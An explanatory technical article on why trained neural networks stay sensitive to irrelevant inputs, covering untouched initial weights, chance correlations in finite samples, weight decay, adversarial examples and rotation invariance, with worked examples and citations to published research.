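# Why Neural Networks Stay Sensitive to Irrelevant Inputs, and What Removes That Sensitivity

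## What counts as an irrelevant input, and how sensitivity to it is measured

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness values of a photograph into a probability for each kind of animal. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set from examples during training. People who build a network usually want its output to depend on some parts of the input and not on others. An animal classifier should respond to the animal and not to the top left corner of the picture. Ordinary training seldom achieves this completely. Residual sensitivity is the response to an irrelevant or unwanted input that remains after training.

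The remaining sensitivity is often too small to show up in test accuracy. It still contributes to adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make the network give a wrong answer), and it clutters attribution maps, the pictures engineers use to see which inputs counted in a prediction. It has several causes that call for different remedies, so the terms need careful definition.

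### The function and its training

We write the network as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. In a typical network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function, most commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Training begins from random weights and lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. With $N$ training examples $(x^{(i)},y^{(i)})$, standard training means

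$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x^{(i)};\theta),\,y^{(i)}\big).$$

Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation. The usual method is gradient descent: compute how the average loss changes with each weight, move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. When the label $y$ is a quantity, a common loss is the squared error $(f(x)-y)^2$. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy, which Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, derives as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

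$$L=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

A probability of 0.5 for the correct class costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01.

Neither loss contains a term for how much the output changes when the input changes. Rajput (2026) starts from this omission in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*. Training ends once the task loss is small, regardless of what the network still responds to.

### Measuring the response

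For a network with a single output, the input gradient is the vector

$$\nabla_x f=\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\Big).$$

If $x_j$ rises by a small amount $h$, the output changes by about $h$ times the $j$-th entry. A network with several outputs has one such vector for each, and stacking them as rows gives the Jacobian,

$$J_{ij}(x)=\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

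Column $j$ of the table shows how each output responds to a small change in input $j$. The table also works for an inner layer, with that layer's activations in place of the outputs.

The L1 and L2 norms each measure the size of a list of numbers with a single number. The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, $\|a\|_1=\sum_i|a_i|$, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, $\|a\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}$. A single entry of 1 has size 1 under both, but a hundred entries of 0.01 have an L1 norm of 1 and an L2 norm of only 0.1. This difference matters because residual sensitivity often consists of many small entries.

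The L2 norm of all the Jacobian's entries together, the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$, has a direct meaning, which Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, work out. Add independent random noise of variance $\epsilon$ to every input. For small noise the output moves by about $J\,\Delta x$. Square that and average over the noise: the cross terms between different inputs cancel, each remaining term contributes $\epsilon J_{ij}^2$, and the expected squared change comes to

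$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)\|_2^2\approx \epsilon\,\|J(x)\|_F^2.$$

The Frobenius norm measures average sensitivity over random directions, but not how unevenly that sensitivity is distributed. The Jacobian's singular values measure this by giving the strength of its response along each of a set of perpendicular input directions. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compares four image models using these values. Barlow Twins responds about equally in all directions, while CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE concentrate their response in a few.

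The Jacobian also depends on the input at which it is measured. A ReLU network is linear within each of many patches of input space. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) write it as $f(x)=J_x x+b_x$, where $J_x$ and $b_x$ are constant within a patch but differ between neighboring patches. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm along closed curves through input space for a network that classified its training images of handwritten digits perfectly. The norm was much lower near training images than away from them. Measuring sensitivity only at familiar inputs can therefore underestimate it at unfamiliar ones.

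### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Some inputs never vary in training, such as the outermost pixels of scanned digits, which may be black in every example. A direction in input space can also stay constant even when each input varies. For example, if two sensors always give the same reading, their difference is always zero. The training data contain no evidence about what the network should do if that difference changes. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) describes the response to such directions inside a network as a result of its random starting weights.

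Other inputs do vary but are noise as far as the label goes. The precise statement uses conditional information. Let $s$ be the relevant inputs, $n$ the input under suspicion and $y$ the label. Then

$$I(n;y\mid s)=H(y\mid s)-H(y\mid s,n),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about $y$ once one knows what stands behind the bar. The quantity $I(n;y\mid s)$ is how much of that uncertainty $n$ removes for someone who already knows $s$. It is never negative. It equals zero exactly when $p(y\mid s,n)=p(y\mid s)$, and in that case $n$ is an irrelevant input. A constant input also gives zero, for the trivial reason that a constant carries no information, so this formula alone cannot tell a constant input from a noisy one.

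When $I(n;y\mid s)>0$, the input $n$ helps predict the label $y$ even when $s$ is known. Rajput calls this "direct influence", and calls the case where the information is zero "screening". If $y=s+\rho n+\varepsilon$, where $s$, $n$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent Gaussians with unit variance, the conditional information is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho^2)$ bits, which is 0 at $\rho=0$ and 0.16 at $\rho=0.5$. At $\rho=0.5$ the best possible predictor uses $n$, and a network that ignores it has a higher loss.

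We condition on $s$ because checking each input against the label by itself can mislead in two ways. First, an exact copy of a relevant input predicts the label well on its own but adds nothing once the original is known. Researchers in feature selection, the choice of which inputs a model should see, call such an input weakly relevant rather than irrelevant. Under Kohavi and John's 1997 definition, which *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) restates, an irrelevant input adds nothing when combined with *any* subset of the others. Second, an input can look useless alone but matter in combination. If the label is 1 when two coin flips differ and 0 otherwise, neither flip predicts the label by itself, but together they determine it. As *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) points out, applying the strict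 definition directly means trying every subset, which is infeasible unless there are few inputs.

The remaining case is the shortcut, an input that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to rely on. Data can show whether an input predicts the label, but whether the task should rely on it is a judgement that no amount of data can settle. Rajput treats the best predictor's dependence on $n$ as a theorem, but describes calling $n$ a nuisance as "interpretive".

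Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. They coded 65 papers and found few that relied on a formal causal definition. In most, researchers objected to a correlation on one of four grounds: it was irrelevant to the task, it would not hold on new data, a human would not use it, or it could do harm. One example is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues examined in 2018. The network had picked up on a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. All four objections apply in this case, but they don't always apply together. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated because both follow the moon. The relationship isn't causal, but it is stable, and someone could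 reasonably use it to forecast tides.

Conditional information also misses some shortcuts. Bell and Wang discuss a classifier that tells cows from camels partly by grass and sand. If the animal in the picture fully determines the label, then $I(\text{background};y\mid\text{animal})=0$, and the background is irrelevant by this formula. But a network has to infer the animal from pixels, which it does imperfectly, so the background does add information to what the network has inferred. Rajput treats real examples, such as scanner artefacts, as hypotheses about direct influence until someone establishes that influence.

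### Weights and effects

It is tempting to measure sensitivity by looking at the weights attached to an input. In a network with more than one layer this can mislead badly. For two layers without biases, $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, Walker and colleagues' expression for the Jacobian is

$$J_x=W_2\,Q_x\,W_1,$$

where $Q_x$ is a diagonal table with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active at $x$ and a 0 for each that is not. The response to input $j$ is thus a sum, over active units, of the weight coming in from $x_j$ times the weight going out. Suppose $x_j$ feeds two active units with weight 0.8 each, and their outgoing weights are $+1$ and $-1$. The effect is $0.8-0.8=0$. Both first-layer weights are large and the output does not move.

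The size of a whole neuron's weights can also be only loosely related to how much the neuron contributes to performance. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) compares the two, using a game-theoretic score to measure contribution. They were only weakly related in networks just large enough for their task. The relationship was stronger in larger networks, and with an L1 penalty on the weights it was strong at every size.

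The gradient of the whole function is therefore the better measure, but cancellation is fragile. In the example above, if one of the two units switches off, the effect jumps from 0 to 0.8 in size. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports a very similar effect in a network with sixteen hidden units that scores how acceptable an action is in a small simulated world. Two of the network's input features, the channel through which a request arrives and an added noise value, should not affect the score. In each of five runs, the hidden unit with the largest share of its weight norm on those features had between 38 and 69 per cent there. Yet swapping the channel or the noise moved the output by no more than about 0.008, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a random disturbance of the weights, the same swap moved it by 0.57 to 0.99.

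A network can also depend on an input even where the gradient for that input is zero. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to stop outputting one feature of their input while still outputting fifteen others. In 100 of these networks, the output for that feature fell to nearly zero, and its score as a detector of the feature was 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Resetting a single bias to its earlier value raised the score to 0.815. The feature still increased the sum entering its output's ReLU, but the bias kept that sum below zero, where the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero. It therefore makes sense to take the gradient at many points and check it against the effect of actually changing the input.

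### Planting an input that cannot matter

With natural data, nobody knows for certain which inputs are irrelevant. If the gradient on an image's background looks noisy, the network might be responding to irrelevant pixels, or the background might hold a clue people have missed. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by adding an input they have made irrelevant to the training data, then measuring the trained network's response to it.

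Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, added an irrelevant input to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced the top left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels, drawn separately for each image from a uniform distribution, so the patch could not help predict the label. They then trained an ordinary image network on these images. Its input gradient on the patch was consistently nonzero across test images, and its test accuracy hardly changed. Because the pixels were random, this experiment tests sensitivity to noise, and testing sensitivity to an unvarying input would require a constant patch, such as solid grey.

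A nonzero gradient is a weak finding by itself, since almost no computed gradient is exactly zero. Planted inputs are more useful as a basis for comparison. Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, add simulated irrelevant inputs to the real ones, train the network, score every input's importance and delete the lowest scorers. They use the number of planted inputs that remain to estimate what share of the remaining real inputs is also irrelevant, and repeat the procedure until that share is acceptably low. On simulated data with 784 inputs, 64 of them informative, the procedure kept an average of 61.9 informative inputs and 7.4 irrelevant ones.

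Another of their simulations shows that irrelevant inputs can be harmful. The 64 informative inputs differed between the two classes in spread but not in average. With all 784 inputs, the network's test error was 49.4 per cent, close to guessing. After the deletions it was 0.5 per cent, even though only 23 of the informative inputs remained.

### A small linear example

A regression problem with known ingredients makes all of this easy to put into numbers. The label is

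$$y=x_1+\varepsilon,$$

where $x_1$ has unit variance and $\varepsilon$ is noise of standard deviation 1. The model also receives 1,000 further inputs, independent of each other, of $x_1$ and of $y$, each with unit variance. Another 100 inputs are zero in every training example. There are 10,000 training examples. The model is linear, $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j$, with 1,101 weights, and standard training minimises its average squared error. The starting weights are random with standard deviation about 0.03, which is roughly $1/\sqrt{1101}$, a common way to scale them.

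| Inputs | Number | In training | Ideal weight | Typical L2 norm of starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant ($x_1$) | 1 | varies, predicts $y$ | 1 | 0.03 |
| Noise | 1,000 | vary, unrelated to $y$ | 0 | 0.95 |
| Constant | 100 | always zero | 0 | 0.30 |

The model has a single layer, so no later layer can cancel a weight. The input gradient is the vector of weights at every $x$, and any weight other than $w_1$ that isn't zero after training is residual sensitivity. None of the inputs is a shortcut, and the ideal weights give an expected squared error of 1, which is the variance of $\varepsilon$ and the lowest error any predictor can achieve.

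Before training, the 1,000 noise inputs together add a variance of about 0.9 to the model's predictions, nearly as much as the variance of the label noise. The 100 constant inputs add nothing on the training examples, whatever their weights.

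## Weights that training never changes

In the running example, training doesn't change the weights on the 100 constant inputs, because gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and these inputs are always zero. Training also leaves the weights unchanged along any direction in which the training examples have no component.

To derive this, take one hidden unit with incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$, and let $s$ be the sum that enters its ReLU. Let $\eta$ be the step size and $v$ a direction with $v\cdot x^{(i)}=0$ for every training example. Then

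$$\begin{aligned}
s^{(i)}&=w\cdot x^{(i)}+b,\\
\frac{\partial L^{(i)}}{\partial w}&=\frac{\partial L^{(i)}}{\partial s^{(i)}}\,x^{(i)},\\
v\cdot\Delta w&=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i\frac{\partial L^{(i)}}{\partial s^{(i)}}\,\big(v\cdot x^{(i)}\big)=0.
\end{aligned}$$

The labels, the loss and the later layers affect each update only through $\partial L/\partial s$, which is a single number per example. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, and it has no component along $v$ because none of those inputs has one. This also holds for training on small random batches. Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately, also leaves the weight on an always-zero input coordinate unchanged, but it can move weights along an unvarying direction that combines several coordinates.

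So each of the 100 weights keeps its random starting value, drawn with standard deviation 0.03. The average absolute value of a zero-mean normal variable is about 0.8 standard deviations, so their absolute values sum to about $100\times0.024=2.4$. Testing on data from the same source cannot reveal these weights, because the inputs are zero there too. If a change of equipment later made all 100 inputs vary with unit variance, the expected squared error would rise by 0.09.

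He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, derive the same result for linear regression. Every choice of weights on the constant inputs minimises the loss equally well, so the random initialisation alone determines their final values. Two networks initialised differently therefore end up with different weights on these inputs, which is one reason their attribution maps differ.

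The weights on constant inputs stay exactly at their starting values only if the constant is zero. If the 100 inputs are stuck at 0.5 instead, their weights act as extra biases and receive updates, but each update is the same for all 100. Training therefore changes only the average of these weights, and the 99 independent differences between them keep their starting values. Subtracting each input's mean before training sets the constant inputs to zero, so their weights no longer change.

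### Networks with a hidden layer

In a network with a hidden layer, the leftover weights of different units could in principle cancel in the output. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that they usually don't. Their network has $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x).$$

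Each first-layer weight starts as a normal random number with variance $1/d$. The outgoing weights $u_i$ are set randomly to $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ and stay fixed, so gradient descent trains only the first layer. There are two classes, and the sign of $f$ gives the prediction. The training inputs all lie in a subspace of dimension $d-\ell$, which leaves $\ell$ perpendicular directions in which they never vary. The proof assumes nothing else about the number of examples or how they are arranged.

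Let $x_0$ be any point in the data subspace, and let $k$ be the number of hidden units active there. With probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random start, the part of the input gradient perpendicular to the data satisfies

$$\big\|\nabla_x^{\perp} f(x_0)\big\|_2\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

This part of the gradient is the sum of $u_i\hat w_i$ over the active units, where $\hat w_i$ is the component of $w_i$ perpendicular to the data. Training never changes $\hat w_i$, so it is still the original random vector. It also doesn't affect which units are active at $x_0$, because $x_0$ has no perpendicular component. The $k$ terms in the sum are therefore independent random vectors. Each has $\ell$ entries of variance $1/(md)$, so the sum's expected squared length is $k\ell/(md)$. The extra 2 leaves a margin so that the bound holds with high probability.

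With $d=1{,}000$, $\ell=500$ and half the hidden units active, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5\times500/2{,}000}\approx0.35$ and the typical value is 0.5. Training can change these values only by changing how many units are active. The linear running example follows the same pattern without the factor for active units, giving $\sqrt{100/1101}\approx0.30$.

Melamed and colleagues also prove that a nearby input has a different prediction, which a large gradient alone doesn't guarantee because the gradient may change between the two points. Their perturbation adds the vectors $\hat w_i$ of the units with negative outgoing weights and subtracts those of the units with positive ones. If the current prediction is positive, moving along this sum raises the input to every negative unit and lowers the input to every positive one, because each $\hat w_i$ overlaps strongly with itself and only weakly with the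 others. If the prediction is negative, the perturbation is reversed. The direction depends only on the starting weights, so the same direction works for every point in the subspace, with only its sign and length changing.

This second theorem requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which is a demanding condition. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\ell=500$, it covers only networks with at most two hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call the requirement that $\ell$ exceed $m$ by this much a limitation of their proof technique. The constants are also loose. If half of all directions are unvarying and a quarter of the units are both active and of the opposing sign, the theorem's bound on the perturbation's length is 64 times the size of the output $f(x_0)$. An input with entries of about 1 has length $\sqrt d$, so for an output of 1 the perturbation is guaranteed to be shorter than the input only when $d$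 exceeds about 4,100. The lower bound on the gradient doesn't have this condition on $\ell$ and is more useful for networks of ordinary size.

A follow-up, *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), narrows the gap between the two theorems. It proves that, for the same two-layer network and flat data, the function is almost linear along the perpendicular directions over the distance from a data point to its adversarial example. The gradient at the data point therefore approximates how the function changes along those directions over that distance.

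### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

The leftover comes from the random starting weights, so making those weights smaller reduces it. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\beta$, Melamed and colleagues show that the perpendicular gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$, again with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. Choosing $\beta=1/(d\sqrt2)$ brings this bound below $1/\sqrt d$. For $d=1{,}000$, the starting weights are then about 45 times smaller than usual, and the perpendicular gradient is at most 0.032.

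Small initial weights can slow training. He et al. show that in linear networks with several layers, gradient descent may take a long time to move the weights away from zero.

Their other cure is weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, which adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ to the loss. Along an unvarying direction the prediction loss has no gradient, so the penalty is the only thing that moves the weights. Each step multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$, and after $T$ steps

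$$\hat w^{(T)}=(1-\eta\lambda)^T\,\hat w^{(0)}.$$

The perpendicular gradient falls below $1/\sqrt d$ once $(1-\eta\lambda)^T\le1/\sqrt{2d}$. With $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda=0.0005$ and $d=1{,}000$,

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\sqrt{2000}}{0.1\times0.0005}\ \approx\ \frac{3.80}{0.00005}\ \approx\ 76{,}000\text{ steps}.$$

In the running example, 76,000 steps would reduce the summed absolute weights on the constant inputs from 2.4 to about 0.05. With 50,000 training images in batches of 128, that is about 194 passes through the data. Many training runs are shorter, and many also reduce the step size during training, which slows the decay by the same factor.

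The penalty barely changes useful weights. With this $\lambda$, it moves the ideal weight on $x_1$ from 1 to about 0.9998, because the prediction loss keeps that weight near 1. The prediction loss has no effect on the weights on the constant inputs, so even a very weak penalty eventually removes them, though a weaker penalty takes longer.

Melamed and colleagues tested both cures on networks in which they trained every layer. After ordinary training on seven points along a line in a two-dimensional space, the decision boundary (the set of inputs where the prediction switches class) passed close to the points. Dividing the starting weights by 3, or adding weight decay, moved the boundary much further from the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. They saw the same pattern in a five-layer network.

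They also attacked three-layer networks trained on two larger datasets: random points on a sphere in 28 dimensions, placed inside a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST, a set of scanned handwritten digits, reduced to its 32 directions of greatest variance. The smaller the first layer's starting weights were, the larger the perturbation needed to change the label, whether it could point in any direction or only perpendicular to the data subspace. Attacks within the subspace remained about as easy, as the theory predicts, because training does change the weights there. But real digits don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, as these did after the reduction to 32 dimensions.

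### When nothing is exactly constant

Real images vary a little in almost every direction. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance in MNIST and 153 account for 95 per cent. For CIFAR-10, the figures are 98 and 216. The remaining directions have small but nonzero variance, so training still updates the weights along them.

These updates are slow. He and colleagues show that if the data vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ in a direction, gradient descent takes time proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ to converge in that direction. Suppose the 100 constant inputs of the running example instead vary slightly, with $\sigma=0.01$. With a step size of 0.1, the error in the weight on $x_1$ shrinks by a fifth at every step, while the error in the weight on one of these 100 inputs takes about 35,000 steps to halve.

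These weights also don't settle at zero. In a finite sample, the flicker correlates with the label noise by chance, so the best-fitting weight has a typical size of $1/(\sigma\sqrt N)$, the same dependence that He and colleagues derive. With 10,000 examples and $\sigma=0.01$, this is about 1, roughly thirty times the starting value. If training ran to convergence, the absolute values of the 100 weights would sum to about 80 instead of 2.4. An irrelevant input that varies slightly can therefore do more damage than one that doesn't vary at all, and the damage increases with longer training.

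Conversely, a network can make too little use of a low-variance direction that carries information about the label. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) use the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies less but separates the remaining cases. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, they prove that the number of training steps needed along a low-variance direction grows with the square of the ratio between the high-variance direction's standard deviation and its own. The loss can be close to zero long before the network has learned to use the beak properly.

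They then trained image networks far past the usual stopping point. On MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, the training loss was near zero after about 10 passes, but robust accuracy kept rising for much of the 1,000 passes. An optimiser that takes larger steps in flat directions made it rise faster. On CIFAR-10, after up to 4,000 passes, the networks still classified about 60 per cent of test images correctly when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. Networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, did not become more robust with longer training.

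The CIFAR-10 figure is doubtful because it is higher than the 47 per cent that Haldar and colleagues quote for a network with adversarial training, which is designed to resist such attacks. They tested only with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps up the gradient of the loss. After thousands of training passes that gradient can be almost zero, so the attack may have no direction to follow and fail even if adversarial examples are close by. Attacks that don't rely on the gradient would show whether this explains the high figure.

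The no-update argument also applies to inner layers, with the previous layer's activations in place of the inputs. But those activations change during training, so a direction in which they don't vary at the end may have varied earlier. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* tests this on a CIFAR-10 network. As training went on, the Jacobian became concentrated in the directions in which the activations varied most. But low-variance directions still held a substantial share of it, and it took considerably more directions to account for the Jacobian than for the activations. The paper attributes this partly to the shifting activations and partly to the influence of later layers.

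### Curved data and the dimpled manifold

The theory is harder to extend to curved data. For points on a circle in a plane, the direction perpendicular to the circle at one point is tangent to it a quarter of the way round. The points as a whole vary in every direction in the plane, so the no-update argument, which requires a direction in which the data don't vary, doesn't apply. Melamed and colleagues leave curved data as an open problem, and the two 2024 theory papers don't solve it. One covers only flat subspaces, and the other covers only box-shaped data and linear models.

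Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, had earlier proposed an explanation meant to cover curved data as well. A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and they assume that natural images lie on or near one. They propose that training first brings the decision boundary very close to the whole image manifold, a phase they call clinging. Training then slowly bends the boundary into shallow dimples, so that examples of one class lie on one side and the rest lie on the other. In this model, an adversarial example is an image moved a short distance off the manifold and across the boundary.

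Leftover weights are enough to produce dimples when the data are flat. If the output at a data point is $f(x)$ and the slope in some perpendicular direction is $g$, the boundary lies at a signed distance of about $-f(x)/g$ in that direction, so the sign of $f$ determines which side of the data it is on. A steeper slope makes the dimples shallower. Shamir and colleagues also propose that training itself builds up large perpendicular gradients because these make the examples easier to fit. This is possible in their three-dimensional demonstration because the data lie at a height of 0.5 instead of zero, so the weights on the height receive updates.

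For natural images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. They confined attacks to directions either along the manifold or perpendicular to it. Perpendicular attacks needed perturbations only 1 to 3 per cent longer than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks along the manifold needed perturbations 3.6 to 6.2 times as long.

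These ratios are weaker evidence than they appear, because a network with a completely random gradient would show a similar gap. Almost all directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. With $n$ pixel values and a surface of $k$ dimensions, the expected ratio for a random gradient is $\sqrt{n/k}$.

| Dataset | Ratio expected from a random gradient | Ratio measured |
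|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.7 |

The preference for perpendicular directions was stronger than chance only on CIFAR-10. The other two results fit a simpler account, in which unchanged random weights leave sensitivity in all directions and training adds sensitivity along the surface. Small differences are hard to interpret because the autoencoder only approximates that surface.

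Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided that difficulty by generating their own images. Each shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. Because they knew the generating process, they could move along the true manifold and recompute the correct label after every change. They trained on 66 million images and reached 98.75 per cent accuracy. The most effective attack along the manifold lowered this to 94.8 per cent, while barely visible pixel changes lowered it to 12.86 per cent. This is good evidence that sensitivity off the manifold persists on curved data, even with nearly unlimited examples. Adding random noise to the training pixels, which makes the data vary in every direction, removed over 90 per cent of the adversarial errors.

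Some adversarial examples, however, stay on the data manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the manifold's high-dimensional geometry. They trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes one network that trained on a million points and then made no errors on 10 million random ones. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the axes were so far off that parts of the boundary cut through one sphere or the other. The network therefore misclassified some points that lay exactly on the spheres.

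Shamir and colleagues also note that their account does not explain why a perturbation that fools one network often fools another with a different architecture and different random starting weights. There is no reason to expect starting weights that training never changed to match between two independently initialized networks, so at least part of the sensitivity that these attacks exploit must come from something both networks learned from the data.

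## Weights that a finite, noisy sample puts on irrelevant inputs

The 1,000 noise inputs in the running example vary, so training changes their weights. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 erases their random starting values within a few dozen steps. The weights then settle at nonzero values because, in any finite sample, each noise input correlates slightly with the label by chance, and using that correlation lowers the training loss. These final values depend on the sample, not the random start, so two linear models trained on the same examples end up with the same unwanted weights.

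### The size of the chance weights

Suppose the model already has the right weight on $x_1$, so that only the label noise $\varepsilon$ is left to fit. If it puts a weight $w$ on one noise input $x_j$, the average training loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i}\big(\varepsilon^{(i)}-w\,x_j^{(i)}\big)^2\approx\frac1N\sum_i\big(\varepsilon^{(i)}\big)^2-2wc_j+w^2,\qquad c_j=\frac1N\sum_i x_j^{(i)}\varepsilon^{(i)}.$$

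The approximation replaces the sample average of $x_j^2$ with its true value, 1. The loss is lowest at $w=c_j$, where it is $c_j^2$ lower than at $w=0$. Each product $x_j\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so $c_j$, the average of 10,000 of them, has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. A typical noise input therefore gets a weight of about 0.01, positive or negative, which lowers the training loss by about 0.0001.

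With 1,000 such inputs, the training loss falls by about 0.1, from 1 to 0.9. On new data the chance correlations are gone, and the same weights add noise to the prediction. The variance of that noise is the sum of the squared weights, $1{,}000\times0.0001=0.1$, so the expected test error is about 1.1. The absolute values of the weights sum to about $1{,}000\times0.008=8$, compared with a weight of 1 on the only input that matters. An attacker can exploit this second sum by changing many inputs slightly at once.

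Fitting all the weights together makes the noise weights a little larger, because the noise inputs also correlate with each other by chance. If the inputs are normally distributed, the expected square of each noise weight is exactly $1/(N-1{,}002)$.

| Training examples | Typical noise weight | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.032 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 8.4 |
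| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.010 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.8 |

Once the number of examples $N$ is much larger than the number of inputs, the weights on irrelevant inputs shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, so making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. They never become exactly zero, since an average of continuous random numbers equals zero with probability zero.

### Why training cannot tell the axes apart

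The relevant input is easy to identify from the fitted weights, because its weight is near 1 and the others are near 0.01. Setting every weight below 0.1 to zero would cut the excess error from 0.1 to about 0.0001. A symmetry prevents gradient descent from doing this.

Suppose we rotate the input space, replacing the 1,001 varying inputs with 1,001 perpendicular mixtures of them. This loses no information, but the label now depends on all the mixtures, with a weight of about 0.03 on each, so a threshold of 0.1 would delete almost the entire signal. A method that works equally well before and after the rotation can't use such a threshold.

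Write $X$ for the table with the training inputs as rows, $y$ for the labels, and $\hat y(x\mid X,y)$ for the prediction at $x$ after training. A learning method is rotation invariant if, for every rotation matrix $U$,

$$\hat y(Ux\mid XU^\top,y)=\hat y(x\mid X,y).$$

Rotating the training inputs and the test input together leaves the prediction unchanged. If the method uses random numbers, the predictions with and without the rotation need only have the same distribution.

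Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, give four conditions under which a neural network has this property:

1. Every first-layer unit connects to every input.
2. The first-layer weights start at zero or at random values whose distribution has no preferred direction.
3. Gradient descent trains the first layer.
4. The later layers receive information about the input only through the first layer's sums.

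The proof follows the weights through training. Let $W$ be the first layer's weights, so that the sums entering its units are $Wx$. Suppose every input is rotated to $Ux$ and the starting weights to $WU^\top$. The sums don't change, because $WU^\top Ux=Wx$. The gradient for one example has the form $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ depends only on the sums, the later weights and the label. After the rotation it is $\delta x^\top U^\top$, which is the original gradient rotated in the same way as the weights. So after one step the weights are still those of the original run, rotated, and the sums are still unchanged. The same argument applies to every later step. Condition 2 makes the starting weights $WU^\top$ exactly as probable as $W$, so the starting weights don't have to be rotated deliberately.

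Independent normal starting weights with equal variance satisfy condition 2. Uniformly distributed starting weights, another common choice, satisfy it only approximately. Weight decay preserves the rotational symmetry because a rotation doesn't change the L2 norm of the weights.

### What the symmetry costs

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, first derived a bound from this symmetry. In the worst case, the number of examples a rotation-invariant method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs.

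The 2020 paper by Warmuth and colleagues makes the bound explicit for a simple task where the label copies one input. Their $d$ examples are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of $+1$s and $-1$s whose rows are all perpendicular. The label is the first entry of each row, and a coin flip decides whether to reverse the sign of the whole row, label included. A rotation can turn these rows into $d$ vectors that each lie along a different axis, and these vectors are the same whatever the coin flips were. A rotation-invariant method must make the same predictions before and after the rotation. After the rotation, the inputs carry no information about the unseen labels, which are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the best guess is 0, with a squared error of 1. The average loss over all $d$ examples is therefore at least $1-k/d$ after the method has seen $k$ of them.

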